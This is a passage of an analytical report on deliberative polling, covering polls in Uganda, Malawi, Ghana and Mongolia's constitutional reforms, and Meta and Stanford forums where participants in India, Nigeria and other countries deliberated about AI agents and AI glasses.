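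The study's standard, under which both changed and unchanged ratings count as signs that people can take part in setting policy, does not help to choose between these explanations. No pattern of opinion could have counted against the method. A better survey would have asked lowlanders whether they would move if an organisation they trusted had already built the houses and clinic. Comparing their answers with those about the government's plan would show how much distrust mattered. A developer could test for distrust in the same way by asking whether people object to medical advice from any chatbot or only from one run by a foreign company.

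### Who evaluates the method

All the main analyses of the polls in Uganda, Tamale, Nsanje and Tanzania come from people with some connection to Fishkin's lab at Stanford. Fishkin co-authored the Ugandan, Ghanaian and Tanzanian studies. Experts from the lab guided the training of the Malawian team, and Ahuja's project was for a Stanford degree. Fishkin holds a trademark on the name Deliberative Polling, and the trademark supports research at the lab.

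The Tanzanian study had the strongest safeguards. Its other three authors worked at the Center for Global Development. The team registered its hypotheses and survey questions before the event, so it could not choose the most flattering outcomes later, and it published its data. But the discrepancies between the study's text and tables are a reason for outsiders to check the analysis.

Researchers without these ties have mostly tested other kinds of meeting and found smaller effects on policy opinions. The forum in São Tomé hardly changed people's private answers, and groups in Kampala made decisions close to what residents had wanted beforehand. These meetings were shorter or lacked a balanced briefing, so the smaller effects may not be due to who did the research.

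A more recent experiment in Malawi used a coin toss to decide which of 290 village committee members to invite to a discussion with their member of parliament. *Climate, Development, and the Future of Democratic Accountability*, by IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, reports that the invitation had no significant effect on any outcome in one constituency. In the other, it raised approval of the politician by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The institute had hoped to make people favour longer-lasting infrastructure, but 86% of members in one constituency and 91% in the other already leaned that way. The evaluation is independent of Stanford, but the institute was testing its own format.

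*Policy Deliberation and Voter Persuasion* (López-Moctezuma 2020) reports an experiment with two political parties in the Philippines. The parties won a larger share of the vote when candidates discussed their platform with voters in small meetings than when they presented the same platform in campaigns where voters only listened. This supports the idea that discussion has an effect that one-way information does not. Like the Malawian result, it also suggests that a discussion can benefit whoever hosts it.

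To measure the effects of public participation, researchers in a Kenyan trial assigned 200 villages to choose a health project by consultation, voting or deliberation, and compared them with about 1,800 others. ICLD's *Designing Local Democracy for Health* reports that infant mortality fell by an average of 22% in the participating villages. This average combines all three methods, and the projects may have saved lives however villagers chose them. Comparing the three methods would be a fairer test of deliberation.

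If an AI developer hosted a deliberation, participants might leave with a better opinion of the company as well as more knowledge. The developer could guard against this by having an outside team register the questions and analyse the answers. That team could also assign some participants at random to an event run by someone else and, a few months later, compare what the two groups think of the company and its chatbot.

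## What governments do with the results

Mongolian law requires parliament to hold a deliberative poll before it changes certain parts of the constitution, but parliament does not have to follow the result. After the first national poll, in 2017, it adopted one change that participants had come to support and another that they had turned against. Parliament ordered the government to draft another amendment before the second poll, in 2023, and officials later used that poll to justify the amendment. There is much less evidence of what officials did with the results in Uganda, Malawi and other African countries.

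### A mayor's promise in Ulaanbaatar

Mongolia's capital held the country's first deliberative poll on 12 and 13 December 2015. Participants discussed 14 large infrastructure projects that the city would have to borrow money for. Of the 1,502 residents who answered the first survey, 317 took part, in 20 groups. Dorjkhuu (2016), a moderator at the event, reports no significant differences between participants and the other 1,185 in sex, schooling, age, employment, marital status or income. With so many non-participants, a gap of about 6 percentage points would have been significant, compared with 18 in Tamale, so this is a much better check of whether the two groups were alike.

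Participants rated better heating for schools and kindergartens highest, at an average of 0.94 out of 1, followed by protecting two rivers (0.93) and an eco-park for recycling waste (0.92). As in Tamale, they considered every proposal desirable both before and after deliberation.

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia's First Deliberative Poll* reports that the mayor co-chaired the advisory committee and pledged during the event to carry out the participants' priorities. Stanford News' *Collaboration at Stanford leads to Mongolian parliament passing law* reports that the mayor then issued an executive order requiring the city's borrowing to follow the participants' ranking. Few officials anywhere commit so firmly, but differences of 0.01 are a weak basis for deciding which project comes first. Neither account reports which projects the city completed.

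Dorjkhuu found the participants enthusiastic and willing to speak freely. Probably 90.9% of them disagreed that their moderator sometimes tried to influence the group. The article's table seems to show that 90.9% agreed, but this is unlikely because 98.1% said their moderator gave everyone a chance to take part. In the 2017 national poll, 17.2% thought their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

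### The law and the first national poll

The mayor's co-chair, Gombojav Zandanshatar, was a member of parliament and senior adviser to Fishkin's centre at Stanford. He used the Ulaanbaatar poll to persuade parliament to pass the Law on Deliberative Polling on 9 February 2017. Parliament must now hold a poll before it amends certain provisions, including some on parliament, the president and the prime minister. The law also requires polls for some local projects and public-space planning, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*.

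The first national poll followed in April. The National Statistical Office selected 1,568 households across the country and interviewed one adult in 1,515 of them. It invited 785 of these people to the capital, and 669 (85%) came for both days (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017, *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*). Women made up 53% of participants, so the poll did not have the surplus of men seen in Uganda and Malawi. It also showed that recruiting a national sample is feasible in a large, thinly populated country, at least when the state's statisticians do it.

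The next table compares support for four proposals with the constitutional amendment that parliament passed in November 2019.

| Proposal | Before | After | Adopted in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | No |
| Limit presidents to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% | Yes |
| Have parliament and local councils elect the president | 36% | 33% | No |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 57% | 73% | Yes |

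Participants turned against a second chamber because their expectations of it changed. The share who thought it would provide effective oversight of the lower house fell from 70% to 38%, while the share who expected the same parties to control both chambers rose from 43% to 59%. The share who agreed it would create too many politicians rose from 48% to 57%.

### A dispute over the questions and the briefing

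Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu, a law professor at the National University of Mongolia, wrote the main critique of the poll, *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (2017). Odonkhuu objected that the ruling Mongolian People's Party had chosen all six themes and appointed every member of the council in charge. The law required members to be independent but did little to protect their independence.

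The briefing booklet gave five pages to a proposed State Control Organization, a new body to hold officials to account, and one or two pages to each of the other issues. It described the proposed body as "the best model". Odonkhuu also argued that some questions, such as one about clarifying the principles for appointing judges, encouraged people to answer yes.

Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions Odonkhuu quoted did not exist and that the third was balanced when read in full. Each proposal had a page in the booklet with arguments for and against side by side, and moderators directed participants to it. Almost all participants had received the booklet before the weekend or on arrival.

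The reply answers the charge of leading questions fairly well, but it is less convincing on the charge of an unbalanced booklet. The booklet's total length of 59 pages does not explain why one proposal got five of them. People who received the booklet on arrival also had little time to read it.

Neither point addresses Odonkhuu's most serious complaint, about what politicians did with the answers. A parliamentary working group used general support for clearer rules on appointing judges to justify a proposal that parliament appoint the Supreme Court. It also used support for more accountability to justify proposing the State Control Organization, although the council had reported that participants received information about means of accountability, not about founding a new constitutional body. Even a perfectly balanced question cannot prevent this if its subject is broader than the decision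 that follows.

### What parliament adopted

Both proposals disappeared from a later draft, after scholars had reviewed the text and parliament had collected comments from 327,375 citizens. *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) describes this stage and the months of negotiation between the parties and the president that followed in 2019. The commenters were self-selected, but this wider consultation let critics challenge the working group's interpretation of the poll.

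Fishkin and Zandanshatar credit the poll with screening out the second chamber and the indirect election of the president. The results are weaker evidence of the poll's influence than this suggests. The second chamber was mainly an opposition idea, and the ruling party held 65 of the 76 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution alone, so it gave up little by dropping the idea. Indirect election was mostly the ruling party's own proposal, but only 36% supported it before deliberation, so an ordinary survey would also have shown that it lacked majority support.

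The proposal for the prime minister to have power over the cabinet was popular with participants, and parliament adopted it. But it was also one of the opposition Democratic Party's three demands in the final negotiations, so parliament might have adopted it without the poll.

The six-year presidency is a better test because most participants supported it before deliberating and only a minority did afterward, a change that an ordinary survey would have missed. Parliament adopted it anyway, but kept direct elections. Politicians may have had good reasons, but they did the opposite of what most participants seemed to want on the proposal where they had learned something new from the deliberation.

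### An amendment ordered before the poll

In August 2022, Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a limit on how many ministers could also sit in parliament. Parliament changed the law on amending the constitution on 24 August and removed the limit from the constitution the next day. It held no national poll, even though the limit was part of the 2019 amendment and concerned the balance between parliament and the government. The amendment procedure is meant to restrain parliament, but a majority large enough to change the constitution can also change that procedure.

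That month, Mongolia's parliament also ordered the government to draft an amendment on the number of seats and the electoral system. It did not decide to hold a poll until 22 December, and it set a deadline of 20 February 2023 for the poll.

An 11-member council drew up 57 questions. Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* reports that a parliamentary committee recommended fewer questions, different wording and a new question about fully revising the constitution. The Parliament of Mongolia's *The Questions of the Deliberative Polling were turned in* confirms that the council included the committee's suggestions. Even so, one council member said that no party, official or leader had influenced the process, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Key concerns of Mongolian public revealed by deliberative democracy event* (2023).

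The final 22 questions stayed secret until the event. In the Parliament of Mongolia's *We are awaiting what political and social questions will be answered*, officials explained that people might otherwise change their opinions after listening to others. The concern is reasonable, but secrecy also kept outsiders from objecting to the wording while the council could still change it.

Interviewers surveyed 1,570 people, and about 800 met on 14 and 15 February. Odonkhuu puts attendance at 795 and parliament puts it at 801. Parliament's breakdown by place adds up to 621, so it leaves out 180 people.

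The council delivered 22 recommendations two days later. Parliament of Mongolia's *Recommendations based on the results of the “Deliberate and Resolve” Deliberative Polling* include these four on the constitution and elections:

- Pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 amendment. Parliament had not yet passed 15 of the 30.
- Do not revise the constitution.
- Improve parliament's capacity to represent citizens.
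- Combine majority voting with proportional representation in parliamentary elections.

On 31 May, parliament amended the constitution to raise the number of seats from 76 to 126, with 48 of them filled by proportional representation. The second recommendation probably referred to a complete revision, so the amendment did not flatly contradict it. But Odonkhuu reports that most participants also opposed frequent amendments, and this amendment was the third in four years.

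### Did participants ask for more politicians?

The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* reports 82% support for a larger parliament and 71% for the mixed electoral system. Odonkhuu argues that the authorities read too much into the answers. A parliament could represent citizens better by, for example, including more women and young people or letting Mongolians abroad vote. The recommendation does not mention extra seats.

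A background study by Mongolia's national legal institute offers some evidence for both sides. Хууль зүйн үндэсний хүрээлэн's *Үндсэн хуулийн 21 дүгээр зүйлийн 21.1 дэх хэсэгт холбогдох тандан судалгаа* (2023) cites a guide to the poll's questions for the argument that more members of parliament would improve oversight of the government. If participants read this guide, they may well have understood that "capacity" could mean more seats. But the study reports support for the mixed system of between 46.5% and 48.8%, far below the lab's 71%.

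The two figures can both be right, because the lab counted only people with an opinion for or against. If 48.8% of all participants supported the system and they made up 71% of those with an opinion, then about 31% had no opinion. This is only a possible explanation, because the study's sentence is unclear and also mentions citizens living abroad. If it is correct, fewer than half of the participants supported a change the lab describes as having "very high support".

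### Whether a poll gives a government cover

A government can use a poll to justify what it already wants by holding one only when it expects to like the answer, leaving out options it dislikes, or asking a vague question and deciding afterwards what the answer means. Odonkhuu warned in 2017 that the process could "merely legitimize the dominance" of those pushing for reform.

The 2023 poll partly supports this. Parliament chose the subject of the amendment before it consulted anyone, skipped a poll when it wanted a quick change, and helped shape the questions. The government also dropped clauses on the Constitutional Court's independence, which the prime minister said needed more public debate.

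However, other parties also wanted the change, so the ruling party was not using the poll to force through something only it supported. In June 2022, 21 of the 36 registered parties had signed a declaration that included both more seats and a mixed electoral system. In the final vote, 66 of the 68 members present voted in favour. Proportional representation also tends to help smaller parties, and the ruling party had won more than 80% of the seats in 2020 with about 46% of the vote. It had originally proposed 152 seats, but settled on 126 after public meetings that drew over 62,000 people.

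All the parties gained from having more seats to fill, so their agreement does not show that the public wanted more members. In 2017, 57% of informed participants worried that a second chamber would mean too many politicians. A direct question about adding 50 members, with their cost, would have shown whether the public supported the change.

The poll results and recommendations also gave critics evidence, without which Odonkhuu could not have argued that politicians had misread the public. A closed process, like the one that produced Mongolia's amendments in 2000, provides no such evidence. Organisers could make misreading harder by publishing, before anyone votes, what each possible result would commit the government to do.

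Parliament also acted on some of the less convenient recommendations. In July 2023, it passed a new law on political parties that covered their finances, one of the subjects participants had considered urgent.

Local polls have continued. UNDP's *Rebuilding Trust Through Participation* describes one in Tumentsogt, the first in rural Mongolia. The national law may soon be tested again, because the president called for constitutional reform before resigning in November amid corruption allegations, according to Euronews' *Mongolia faces snap presidential vote as outgoing leader calls for constitutional reform* (2026).

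### Follow-through in Africa

In Uganda, poll participants wanted small schools and clinics in remote villages, while district officials preferred larger ones. An overview of African deliberation by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, describes the Ugandan polls but does not report whether officials changed their plans or built anything. The polls are therefore evidence of what informed residents wanted, but not evidence that consulting them made any difference.

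The citizens' juries in Malawi's Salima district had a more immediate effect. Organisers chose 20 people at random from each of five constituencies to discuss a local development fund that many residents distrusted. Some jurors went to the district commissioner's office, asked for the budget and received it. The foundation's account ends with the juries about to hand over their recommendations, so it does not show whether anyone spent the money differently.

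Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke, who studied assemblies in Mali, Malawi and The Gambia, identify a basic obstacle: no laws require governments to implement the recommendations. Lack of funding is another, because it limits who can take part and how well organisers document the process. Most of these experiments have been isolated events, with nobody responsible for checking a year later what happened. Mongolia's law gives the results an official recipient and a place in the procedure, though it does not guarantee that the government will act on them.

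Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke find that assemblies can strengthen their members' ability to engage with people in authority, as in the Salima budget request. This benefits 100 people in a district, but it does not replace a decision that affects everyone else.

### How people who stayed at home judge the process

Most of the people a decision affects never attend the deliberative event. *Are Democratic Innovations Legitimate to the Broader Public?* (Kramon, 2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,043 Ghanaians at home to find out how they see deliberative bodies.

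In the first experiment, respondents imagined that their district had money for a local project, such as a school building or clean water, but not enough for every community. They compared pairs of randomly generated scenarios that varied how the district chose the location, whether a party endorsed the choice, and whether the respondent's own community got the project.

Respondents picked the scenario with the current process 37% of the time. The share was 20 percentage points higher with a mini-public, 15 points higher with an open meeting that had decision-making power, and 23 points higher with a discussion between leaders and citizens. The difference between the mini-public and the discussion could be due to chance. Getting the project added 26 points, more than any of these processes.

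The reactions of people whose community lost are more revealing, because winners have little reason to complain. On scales from 1 to 7 for how fair and how democratic each process was, losers rated all three alternatives to the current process above the midpoint. When leaders and citizens had discussed the decision together, losers rated the process fairer than winners rated the current one.

Mini-publics did worse in the second experiment, which was about how to reduce hostility between supporters of Ghana's two main parties. Respondents were 16 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public as the most effective option than to choose a discussion between leaders and citizens. They also preferred more competitive elections to a mini-public. Kramon suggests that some people may not see random selection as democratic, or that respondents expected the same hostility to break out inside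 the group.

Respondents were given brief descriptions of hypothetical decisions and had not watched a government ignore a mini-public's advice. Kramon cites other research in which mini-publics gained legitimacy when leaders followed their recommendations.

Kramon thinks Ghanaians favoured discussions with leaders partly because people there expect leaders to listen and explain themselves. A deliberative poll can partly meet this expectation by having decision makers answer questions in the plenary sessions. Decision makers should not run the small groups, because in Kampala approval of the city authority was higher when its own officials ran them.

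### Whether people expect anyone to act

People have less reason to give up a weekend to deliberate if they expect the government to ignore the result. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke cite Afrobarometer findings that Africans contact local councillors more often where they consider those councillors responsive. Where leaders are unresponsive, people also withdraw from voting and collective action. The causation could partly run the other way, because councillors may respond better to people who keep contacting them.

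Low expectations can bias a sample as well as shrink it. Suppose half of a population expects the government to act on a poll and half does not. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second attend, the first group will make up 64% of participants. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second support a government proposal, 59% of participants will support it at the start, compared with 55% of the population. Organisers could detect this bias by asking everyone in the first survey whether they expect the government to act.

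The attendance figures do not isolate the effect of official interest in the results. In Mongolia in 2017, parliament was waiting for the results and 85% of those invited came. In Tamale, no law required anyone to consider the results, but 85% of those interviewed came. In Kampala, the city had asked for advice, but only 55% came. Pay, distance and interest in the subject also varied. Attendance at the Malawi poll was close to complete, although many participants distrusted the government.

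People should also think harder when they expect the results to change something, but the evidence for this is no better. In Ulaanbaatar, the share of participants who knew how many households lived in apartments rose from 47% to 59%, about the same gain as the average in Tamale. The mayor made the pledge during the event, so it could not have affected who came, and it may have come too late to affect how carefully they listened.

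A strong promise may lead some participants to exaggerate a project's importance, instead of weighing it against others, if they know its rating decides whether their neighbourhood gets money. Governments could instead promise to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. This would give people a reason to take part without making funding depend on each rating. Organisers could test this by including the promise in a random half of the invitations, then comparing the two groups' attendance, knowledge and changes of opinion. People who received different invitations would have to meet separately, or those who knew about the promise would tell the rest.

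## Deliberations about AI in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Turkey

In October 2024, Meta and the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held online deliberative polls about AI in these five countries, with 887 participants. Approval of AI rose in every country, though barely in South Africa, and it is unclear how much of the rise came from learning. Most participants had used AI before, so the results tell us little about people who have never used it. Meta credits only one product change to such a forum, and that forum was an earlier one about virtual reality.

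### Who took part

Participants in the 2024 forum considered how AI agents should interact with users and how much they should do on their own initiative. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a trip. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes the event as five independent deliberations, because organisers recruited each country's sample separately. The control groups had 1,033 people in total.

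Participants talked by video on Stanford's automated platform and questioned experts between discussions. They spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the lab's parent centre, Stanford CDDRL. Nigerians and South Africans must therefore have used English, the first language of fewer than one in ten South Africans.

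Meta helps participants who need equipment, an internet connection or childcare. This makes attending easier, but only for people a polling company has already reached.

Recruitment is best documented for the 2023 forum on chatbots, held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels. About a third were interested in deliberating, and YouGov invited 3,974 of them. The 1,545 who took part were about 9% of those interviewed, compared with 85% in Tamale.

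If people who stayed away differed from participants by 18 percentage points on some question, the 2023 samples would have differed from the population by about 16 points before weighting, compared with less than 3 in Tamale. Chang and colleagues still call the weighted results generalisable to each country's population.

Attendance in India in 2024 was probably better, but still low. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 1,068 people answered the first survey and 271 completed the last one after deliberation, so at most about a quarter of those interviewed took part.

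Control groups do not solve this problem. In 2023, everyone in them had also expressed interest in deliberating, so comparing them with participants cannot show how either group differed from people who said no. The two groups could also differ from each other before deliberation, as in Germany, where they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals compared, when chance would produce about two. Only 40% of the Germans invited to the forum took part, while 81% of the controls finished, and those willing to give up a weekend seem to have been more wary of chatbots that use people's online activity.

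Stanford CDDRL describes the five-country forum's sample as representative specifically by gender, and its participants as varied in education and urban residence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes a later sample, 261 Indians who discussed AI glasses in November 2025, as representative of the general population. The next table compares that sample with India's last completed census, from 2011, and shows how large the gaps between a sample and the population can be.

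| Trait | Participants | India in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 38% | 48% |
| Rural | 18% | 69% |
| Unable to read and write | 0.5% | About a quarter of those aged seven and over |

India has become more urban and more literate since 2011, but not nearly enough to close these gaps. Even if every suburban participant were counted as rural, the rural share would rise only to 37%. About 45% of participants had a university degree, and 83% were under 45. They deliberated in Hindi, which fewer than half of Indians speak as a first language.

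The participants were also keen users of technology, and about 37% spent one to three hours a day using AI tools for work or school. Online panels exclude far more people in India and Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia, where nearly everyone uses the internet.

The lab found almost no differences of opinion between Indians with more and less education, but fewer than 10% of participants, about 25 people, had not finished high school. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin of error on their average would be about 1.2 points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a substantial difference.

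### What they wanted from AI agents

Participants discussed 19 proposals in 2024. They generally wanted AI agents to be open about what they were doing and to let users control what the agents remembered. In India, support rose most, by 17.9 percentage points, for letting users select and update those settings.

Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that 82.8% of Nigerian participants ended up supporting agents that remember past behaviour by default, compared with 58.1% of South African participants. If each country had about 180 participants, the margin of error was about 7 points, so chance does not explain the difference. Recruitment might explain some of it, because online Nigerians are a more select group than online South Africans.

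Almost everyone can support letting users change their settings (90.9% of Nigerians did), since the proposal mentions no drawbacks. The Tamale proposals had the same weakness. Choosing a default is harder, because many users never change it.

The sources disagree about whether men and women wanted different things. Stanford CDDRL found that gender was not a significant or consistent influence across the proposals. But Yadav, in *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia*, describes notable differences, with men generally more supportive, especially of proposals on personalisation and transparency. Hernandez Marquez found the same in *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey*. Combining results from five countries could hide a difference that exists in only two of them. A developer that used the combined results to set defaults for Saudi Arabia might then give women there something they had not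 asked for.

### Where Indians and Americans differed

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held two forums in India and the United States. One, on AI agents, had 503 participants and involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that civil society groups and academics, including some from two Indian institutions, checked the briefing for balance.

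Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if, for example, the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, and wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

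The other forum was about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Meta and Stanford announced 550 participants, but the two country reports list 261 Indians and 319 Americans, a total of 580. Participants were asked who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. The table shows the share who supported each answer after deliberation.

| Who should decide | India | United States |
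|---|---|---|
| Governments | 74.1% | 38.9% |
| People themselves | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| Companies | 53.3% | 23.9% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 50.0% | 19.6% |
| Nobody (no rules) | 37.0% | 24.3% |

Participants rated each option separately, so they could support several. Indian participants supported an average of 2.9 of the five options, and Americans 1.7. At least 11% of Indians must have supported both government decisions and no rules, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. Indians may have been more inclined to agree with whatever they were asked, which would make it misleading to compare a single row of the table across countries.

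Comparing options within each country mostly avoids this problem, and a clear difference remains. Americans favoured leaving the decision to individuals over governments by 29 points. Indians favoured individuals by 8.4 points before deliberating and governments by 2.7 points afterwards, though the later gap is too small to show a clear preference. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules was about 80% in both samples.

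Indians also expected much more from the glasses than Americans did. After deliberation, 84.8% of Indians thought the glasses would help them do what they needed to at work, compared with 35.8% of Americans. But Indian support fell from 52.5% to 39.4% for the most intrusive design, which would always process the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to record. American support for this design was low throughout and ended at 16.0%. The text of the Indian report gives 29.4% instead of 39.4%, but the percentages in its table add up to 100 only with 39.4%.

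The forum was less useful for finding out what Indians thought of user control. Support for recording only on the wearer's command was 81.0% before deliberation and 81.2% afterwards, so an ordinary survey of the same people would have found almost the same level of support.

### Why approval of AI rises

In every forum about generative AI, more people said AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The lab measures this by combining answers to three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life.

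| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.8 |
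| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Eleven rises out of eleven would be very unlikely if approval were as likely to fall as to rise. The two Indian samples also ended at nearly the same level, which suggests the result is repeatable but is not evidence that the briefings were fair.

The organisers attribute such shifts to learning. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, associate director Alice Siu said the 2023 shift "underscores the value of informed discussion". Serban reports that Indian participants answered noticeably more factual questions correctly after the 2024 forum.

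The evidence from 2025 is weaker. Across five questions, Indians' average score rose only from 37% to 43%, less than half the gain in Tamale, while Americans' rose from 38% to 51%. After deliberating about AI wearables, only a third of the Indians could pick the best description of them, slightly fewer than before. Learning about AI also doesn't necessarily make people like it. In 2023, agreement rose most for the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data.

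Participants may instead have come to view AI more favorably by using it. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% during the 2024 forum. At the 2025 glasses forum, 85% of Indian participants consulted a chatbot that the lab had loaded with the briefing. Someone who found the chatbot helpful might well approve more of AI without learning anything about its risks.

The sponsor's framing is another possible cause. Meta chose the four countries in 2023, and it decides which topics are suitable for a forum. In the Indian glasses forum, 50.9% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, compared with 20% of American participants. That share is too large to dismiss, even if some Indian participants may have agreed out of habit.

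However, the briefing left Indians less willing to let the glasses record on their own or to let the AI assistant decide how people use them in public, so if it was meant as an advertisement, it worked poorly. None of the published proposals would have kept the glasses off the market, so the briefing may still have taken the product for granted, even if it was fair about each proposal.

Approval might also have risen because participants were grateful for an interesting weekend. Of the Indians at the glasses forum, 93.3% rated the event valuable. South Africa is the best evidence that goodwill or framing isn't the whole explanation, because approval hardly rose there even though the sponsor and format were the same as in the other four countries in 2024. But South Africans may have enjoyed the event less.

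A smaller part of the rise could come from people who had no opinion at first. On several questions about glasses, the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell from around 10% to 2% or 3%. For example, support for government rules for glasses in public rose by 7.3 points, while the average rating barely moved. Few Indians were undecided at the start, so this would explain less of the change in India.

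The published approval figures don't include the control groups. For the 2023 proposals, however, Chang and colleagues compared participants' changes of opinion with those of the control groups. Of 144 comparisons (36 proposals in four countries), 30 were statistically significant, about four times as many as chance would produce. The 2023 forum therefore changed some opinions about chatbots, though the rise in approval may have had another cause.

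It is harder to tell which arguments changed them. *Beyond Polarization* uses data from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, but could not cleanly match the discussion transcripts to the survey questions. The two reports on glasses also print several of the same quotations from participants, so a reader cannot tell whether an Indian or an American said them. Without knowing who said what, nobody can check whether people's reasons fit the place where they live, as they did for the flood sirens in Butaleja.

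### From floods to chatbots

When Meta announced its first forum on generative AI, Clegg cited the Ugandan polls on disasters and population pressure as a precedent. But the Ugandan participants, like those Chen studied in Tamale, could draw on their daily experience, and few people have comparable knowledge of how AI agents go wrong.

Anyone can draw on ordinary life to judge some questions about AI, such as whether it is acceptable to film strangers without asking or whether a machine should pretend to be a person, so deliberation about these questions should carry over fairly well. Other questions depend on what the system will do. To decide whether an agent should manage someone's savings, people need some idea of how often it makes mistakes and whether they would notice. After deliberation, only 15.8% of the Indian participants in the glasses forum knew what kind of data language models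 use.

Large majorities of the 2024 participants had already used AI, so the forums have mostly missed the hardest case, people who haven't. The 2023 forum is more informative because around 40% of its participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Chang and colleagues found that non-users generally held similar views to users but were more cautious, particularly about chatbots that might offend people. The gaps usually narrowed after deliberation. These results are encouraging, but the non-users belonged to online survey panels and could join a video call, so they had much more in common with chatbot users than most farmers in Bududa do.

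In an earlier set of polls, held in December 2022, several hundred people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa discussed an even less familiar topic: bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the virtual worlds that people enter with a headset. Ciesla and Siu, in *Deliberative Polling in Sub-Saharan Africa*, present these as the first national polls of their kind on the platform without human moderators, and answer critics who doubted that such discussions were viable in the region, given its poverty, inequality and limited access to information and technology.

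The polls were apparently part of a Meta forum that, by the company's count, had 6,488 participants in 32 countries. They show that software can run a discussion among Africans who have internet access, but they are not evidence about people who don't. Participants could also complete the discussion without understanding the metaverse well enough to set rules for it.

The lab concludes from the glasses forum that people would better understand what these devices can do if they had first-hand experience of them. Organisers could test this by lending an AI agent to a random half of participants for a week before the event and including some tasks it is likely to fail. If the two halves reached different conclusions, opinions formed from a briefing alone would be a poor guide to what people want once they have used the product.

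### When criticism is risky

Saudi courts have imprisoned people for posts on social media, and Turkish prosecutors have charged people with insulting the president. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that deliberation has nevertheless gained footholds in authoritarian settings "under the less threatening frame of deliberative governance". Authorities would probably consider a discussion of how an AI agent should behave harmless enough to allow.

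Many of the answers are harmless too. A Saudi participant has little reason to lie about whether an agent should ask clarifying questions. But an agent that remembers conversations is more dangerous where the police might demand the records, and someone worried about this may not want to say so on a video call with strangers. A confidential survey lets that person vote against memory, but the rest of the group will have decided without hearing the objection.

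Support for adapting AI to regional and cultural contexts is especially hard to interpret. Yadav reports that this support rose among Saudi participants after deliberation, and Hernandez Marquez reports that Turkish participants also favoured such adaptation. Participants may have wanted AI to suit their dialect, religion or manners, but a government could claim that they wanted a chatbot that never criticises the government.

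The 2023 forum asked about this more carefully, by having participants rate two proposals. Under the first, chatbots would draw on the views of the user's national organisations whatever their human rights record. Under the second, they would do so only where those views were consistent with fundamental human rights. Before deliberation, German participants rated the first at 4.21 out of 10 and the second at 6.60, while Brazilians rated them almost equally, at 6.17 and 6.23. Stanford CDDRL's summary of the 2024 proposals lists no human rights condition, so developers should not treat the Saudi and Turkish answers as consent to censorship.

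A list experiment lets researchers ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. A random half of the sample sees four ordinary statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that the government could read what I tell an AI agent". People report only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

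This needs a large sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 29 with 180. Organisers could use it in the first survey, which had 1,068 respondents in India, but it would be nearly useless among the participants from one country.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta promised in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) to publish a response to the metaverse forum and explain any action it took. Its overview of the programme, updated in June 2026, gives one example, mute assist, which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in adding this feature to the tools for people who build those worlds.

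Meta is vaguer about the forums on AI. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presented the 2023 results as a complement to expert advice. Later that year, Meta (2024) said that this input had been important in shaping its AI products, but did not name one. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports that the teams that make the devices receive briefings on the findings of the glasses forum.

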